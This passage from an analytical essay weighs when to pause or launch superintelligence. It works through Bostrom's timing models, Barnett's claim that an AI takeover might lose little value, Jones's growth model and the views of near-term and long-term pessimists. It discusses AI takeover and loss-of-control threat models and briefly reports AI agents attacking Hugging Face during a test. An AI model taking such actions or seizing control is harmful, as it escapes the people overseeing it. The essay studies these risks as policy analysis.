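which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if it also made life twice as good.

A long-term pessimist has reason to doubt the 1,400-year life expectancy after the launch. If a later loss of control had a 2 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, life expectancy would be about 48 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 17 per cent. If people lost control but stayed healthy and comfortable, Bostrom's result wouldn't change, because he counts the length and quality of lives and gives no separate weight to self-government.

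Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after it, and s the rate at which the risk falls. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

Above that level, waiting another month saves more lives by making the launch safer than are lost to ordinary deaths in that time. The table gives some waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

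| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If it hardly falls, waiting is usually pointless, and if it falls quickly, a short wait is enough.

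Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people are also moderately reluctant to gamble with their lives, the best wait is about 1.1 years.

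The death rate matters more than any of these. Bostrom assumes, for simplicity, that everyone has the same constant risk of dying. For people to live another 40 years on average, that risk has to be 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the real number. Because people die mostly in old age, far fewer of those now alive would die in the first years of a delay. At the actual rate of 0.76 per cent, Bostrom's formula lengthens the 8-month wait to about 11 years, or slightly less after allowing for the ageing of today's population. His approach therefore supports much longer delays than those in his tables.

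### A short pause just before launch

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before fully deploying it.

Like Alexander's surgical pause, this relies on researchers learning most from the actual system. In the main scenarios, safety research cuts the risk by 70 per cent a year for the first few months after such a system exists, then by 25 per cent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. If the system is ten years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year until then, the best pause lasts about four months for someone who puts the risk today at 20 per cent, and 1.3 years for someone who puts it at 50 per cent.

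Bostrom also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. Instead of setting a fixed launch date, people launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 20 to 17 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk.

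This plan assumes that the first months of the pause are productive and that almost all the danger comes at launch. But Gan's climb is dangerous from the start, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. If developers can't study a powerful system safely, rushing to build one is a worse plan. Rushing can also make the later pause harder to get. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one where a leading company uses up its lead, but he admits that current leads last only a few months.

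He lists many ways a pause could backfire. Besides cheating, overhang and a ban that never ends, he mentions an exemption for national security that would move AI work into the military. A pause might cause a recession and make people fight harder over what is left. If campaigners warn of a catastrophe and none comes, people may ignore later warnings. A pause could also become permanent by accident if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, since each new group of them may postpone the launch again.

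One participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls most of Bostrom's list of ways a pause could fail straw men, and thinks a pause in 2026 is unlikely to come too early, even if one in 2023 would have. The list does mostly describe badly designed or badly timed pauses, which is a good reason to design them carefully. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, and says his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

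### Whose preferences the models leave out

People differ in how long they can wait. Bostrom points out that those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore usually favour speed. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about seventy would disagree, because on that view the young have the most to lose.

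People also care about more than their own health and lifespan. Jan Kulveit objected that most people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for parents and grandparents pulls in the opposite direction from concern for children. He added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a better view.

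Even a modest concern for later generations changes Bostrom's results. Another reader suggested testing this by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case where the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this assumption lengthens the wait from 8 months to about 11 years, even with Bostrom's high death rate, and reduces the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent.

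In the models, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is also equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries. Hardly anyone would accept the certain killing, even though it leaves some people alive to have descendants. Bostrom replies that his simplest model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable.

Some readers worry about fates worse than death. A few people who controlled an obedient superintelligence could mistreat everyone else indefinitely, and a longer life would then mean more suffering. Others complain that he gives too little weight to other ways of extending life, such as ordinary medical research or preserving brains after death. He agrees that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but notes that medical progress has been slow and few people choose preservation.

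In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to the gamble, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He also doubts that people have the preferences assumed in the models. He expects the average person would find it absurd to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030. This is a guess, and people with a fatal illness might answer differently. But the decision affects everyone, so a calculation of average life expectancy can't settle who has the right to make it.

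### Counting everyone who might ever live

In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting future people equally. Each year before humanity settles other star systems, energy from stars that could have supported enormous numbers of people goes to waste. But reducing the risk of losing that future matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses only 1 per cent of it. Cutting the risk of losing the whole future by 1 percentage point is worth about as much, so it would justify that delay. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is justified if it cuts the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

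The two papers answer different questions, so Bostrom hasn't simply changed his mind since then. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, already notes that the person-affecting view favours speed.

Even on the total view, which counts everyone who might ever live, delay carries a risk because the world remains exposed to other dangers in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. If each year of safety work brings a smaller improvement than the last, people should wait to deploy AGI until another year of work would raise the chance of success by no more than the yearly risk from other dangers.

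If other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction a year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. That is far more than the millionth of a point above, but less than the 0.76 points that people alive now would need if AI could end all death. If the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

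The astronomical argument depends on a long and valuable future after the transition, so a long-term pessimist can't simply use it. If people keep control for only 50 years on average once superintelligence exists, a 1-percentage-point cut in the transition risk adds half a year, not 10 million years. Thorstad raises the same difficulty for people who expect high risk in every century.

### Whether AI could replace humans without a loss

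Barnett raises a different objection, that an AI takeover might destroy less of the future's value than an asteroid that wiped out all complex life. The asteroid would leave nobody to have a valuable future, but AI that killed or displaced humans might go on to build a civilisation across many galaxies, with minds that think and perhaps feel. If most of the future's value survived in this way, reducing the risk of an AI takeover would matter less than deflecting the asteroid.

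Barnett accepts that human extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. But he argues that these are the same people who would die waiting for better medicine, so their interest in avoiding extinction has to be weighed against what they would lose from delay. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which impartial utilitarians are supposed to reject. He compares extinction to ordinary generational change, in which everyone alive dies and people with somewhat different values take over. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the special weight many people give extinction risk back to *Astronomical Waste*.

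The objection depends on a strong assumption about the value of a future run by AI after a takeover. If that value is k and a future run by humans is worth 1, preventing a takeover gains 1 − k. If k is 0.5, the astronomical argument is half as strong, but still far stronger than it needs to be to justify a ten-year delay. The argument fails only if k is extremely close to 1 on average, or greater. Someone who thinks an AI future is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as a human one would put the average at 1. Barnett's answer is that we know too little to assume an AI future would be worse.

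Others reply that we know enough to expect a future run by AIs to be worse than one run by humans. Future humans will share our biology and much of our culture, so they will probably care about many of the same things. An AI that took over would not be doing what its makers intended, and might fill the universe with things that matter to nobody. It might also lack consciousness. Barnett answers that people will shape AI through training on human writing, but a system can learn what people value from their writing without valuing it itself. He also says that many of the people who fear a takeover think AIs could be conscious. That is a fair point about consistency, but it isn't evidence that a takeover would go well.

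Another reply is that humans have a claim to their own future, whether or not AI would do more with it. They have obligations to the generations that follow, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to be replaced. As Barnett would point out, this isn't a utilitarian argument, but few people base all their morality on utilitarianism. There is also a practical reason to wait that utilitarians can accept. Humans couldn't reverse an AI takeover, but if they stay in charge, they can still decide to create AI successors later, when they know more about whether such beings would be conscious.

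### Jones on growth and existential risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Chad Jones asks how long a society should use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which is γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

Suppose AI makes people 10 per cent richer each year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of killing them all. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times that year's consumption. If they now value it at six times, the multiple will rise as they get richer and eventually reach ten, at which point another year of use is no longer worthwhile.

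| How fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks (γ) | Years of using AI | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 40 | 33% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 2% |

If γ is 1, each doubling of income brings the same benefit, so people should accept a one-in-three risk of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If γ is 2, they should stop after less than five years.

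Longer lives change this because extra healthy years lose their value much more slowly than extra possessions. If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life by only a sixth, which justifies a single gamble with at most a 14 per cent risk of death. If AI also doubled the length of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 57 per cent. Bostrom notes that Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk when AI reduces mortality. Disagreement about the value of delay may therefore depend largely on how much people expect AI to improve medicine.

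Jones also assumes that society can stop using the AI whenever it chooses. A long-term pessimist would question that, since an economy that has relied on AI for 40 years may have no practical way to stop. Society would then keep running the risk against its will.

### What three views imply about a pause

The table compares the two kinds of pessimist. The near-term pessimist thinks AI would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if it arrived now, but expects no danger after the transition. The long-term pessimist puts the transition risk at only 5 per cent, but expects a 2 per cent chance of losing control every year afterwards, perhaps without anyone dying. Both expect each year of a pause to reduce the transition risk by a tenth. The entries are also based on the assumption that AI would be worth little without humans, which Barnett would dispute.

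| View | One-year pause | Ten-year pause | Indefinite pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, near-term pessimism | Yes | Yes | No, because they would all die waiting |
| People alive now, long-term pessimism | A close call | No, unless AI would do little for health | No, unless losing control would harm them badly |
| Everyone who might live, near-term pessimism | Yes | Yes | No, because it gives up most of the future |
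| Everyone who might live, long-term pessimism | Yes | Yes, above all if it lowers the later risk | Yes, if nothing else can lower the later risk |
| Human self-government, near-term pessimism | Yes | Yes | Only if no safe transition is possible |
| Human self-government, long-term pessimism | Yes, for the extra year | Yes, above all if institutions improve | Yes, if enforcing it leaves people free |

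A near-term pessimist can support a ten-year pause with little need to settle whose interests count, because it would cut the risk from 50 to about 17 per cent, while about 8 per cent of people would die in the meantime. For a long-term pessimist, the same pause cuts the risk by only 3 percentage points, so whether to support it depends on what else they value. It would preserve self-government for ten more years, which is a gain for anyone who values that, but waiting may be a net loss for someone who counts only the health and comfort of people alive now.

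People disagree most about an indefinite pause. If the risk of losing control after a successful transition can't be brought below 2 per cent a year, humans would keep control for about 50 years. Without superintelligence, they might last 1,000 years at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. But most of those years would belong to people not yet born, so they matter little to someone who counts only people alive today.

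### Whether to work on near-term risk first

A long-term pessimist with limited time or money has to decide whether to help people get through the transition or to prepare for the decades after it. The case for starting with the transition is that nobody can improve institutions later if AI kills everyone in the next few years. If people survive, they will know more about the slower dangers and may have AI advisers to help.

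The strength of this case depends on how likely people are to get through the transition. In the formula E = d + p/r, suppose a year's work could cut either the chance of failing the transition (1 − p) or the later hazard (r) by a tenth. If p is 25 per cent, the first option raises it to 32.5 per cent and adds 30 per cent to the expected years of control after the transition, while the second adds 11 per cent. If p is 90 per cent, the first option adds only 1 per cent, and the second still adds 11. The two are equally good when p is about 47 per cent. Someone pessimistic about both periods should therefore usually start with the transition, but someone who fears only the long run should start with the later hazard, unless lowering it is much harder.

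The case for waiting also depends on people still being able to do the later work. Some of that work, such as passing a law that keeps police and soldiers human, may have to come first.

Urgent work also tends to crowd out everything else. There will always be a new model to test or an incident to investigate, and there will never be a week when the slower danger is obviously the most important problem. If each year has a nine-in-ten chance of an emergency that takes up everyone's attention, people who always deal with emergencies first will spend about one year in ten on the long run. Setting aside a fifth of their effort in advance would double that.

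A fixed share could be a mistake if the next few months were decisive, so it makes sense to allow exceptions and decide beforehand what would justify them. Some work serves both purposes. The ability to stop training, for example, is useful against a sudden takeover and could later help people resist a slow one. The split can also vary from person to person. An alignment researcher who worries mainly about the long run may still do the most good by staying in alignment if a constitutional lawyer would be much better at designing institutions.
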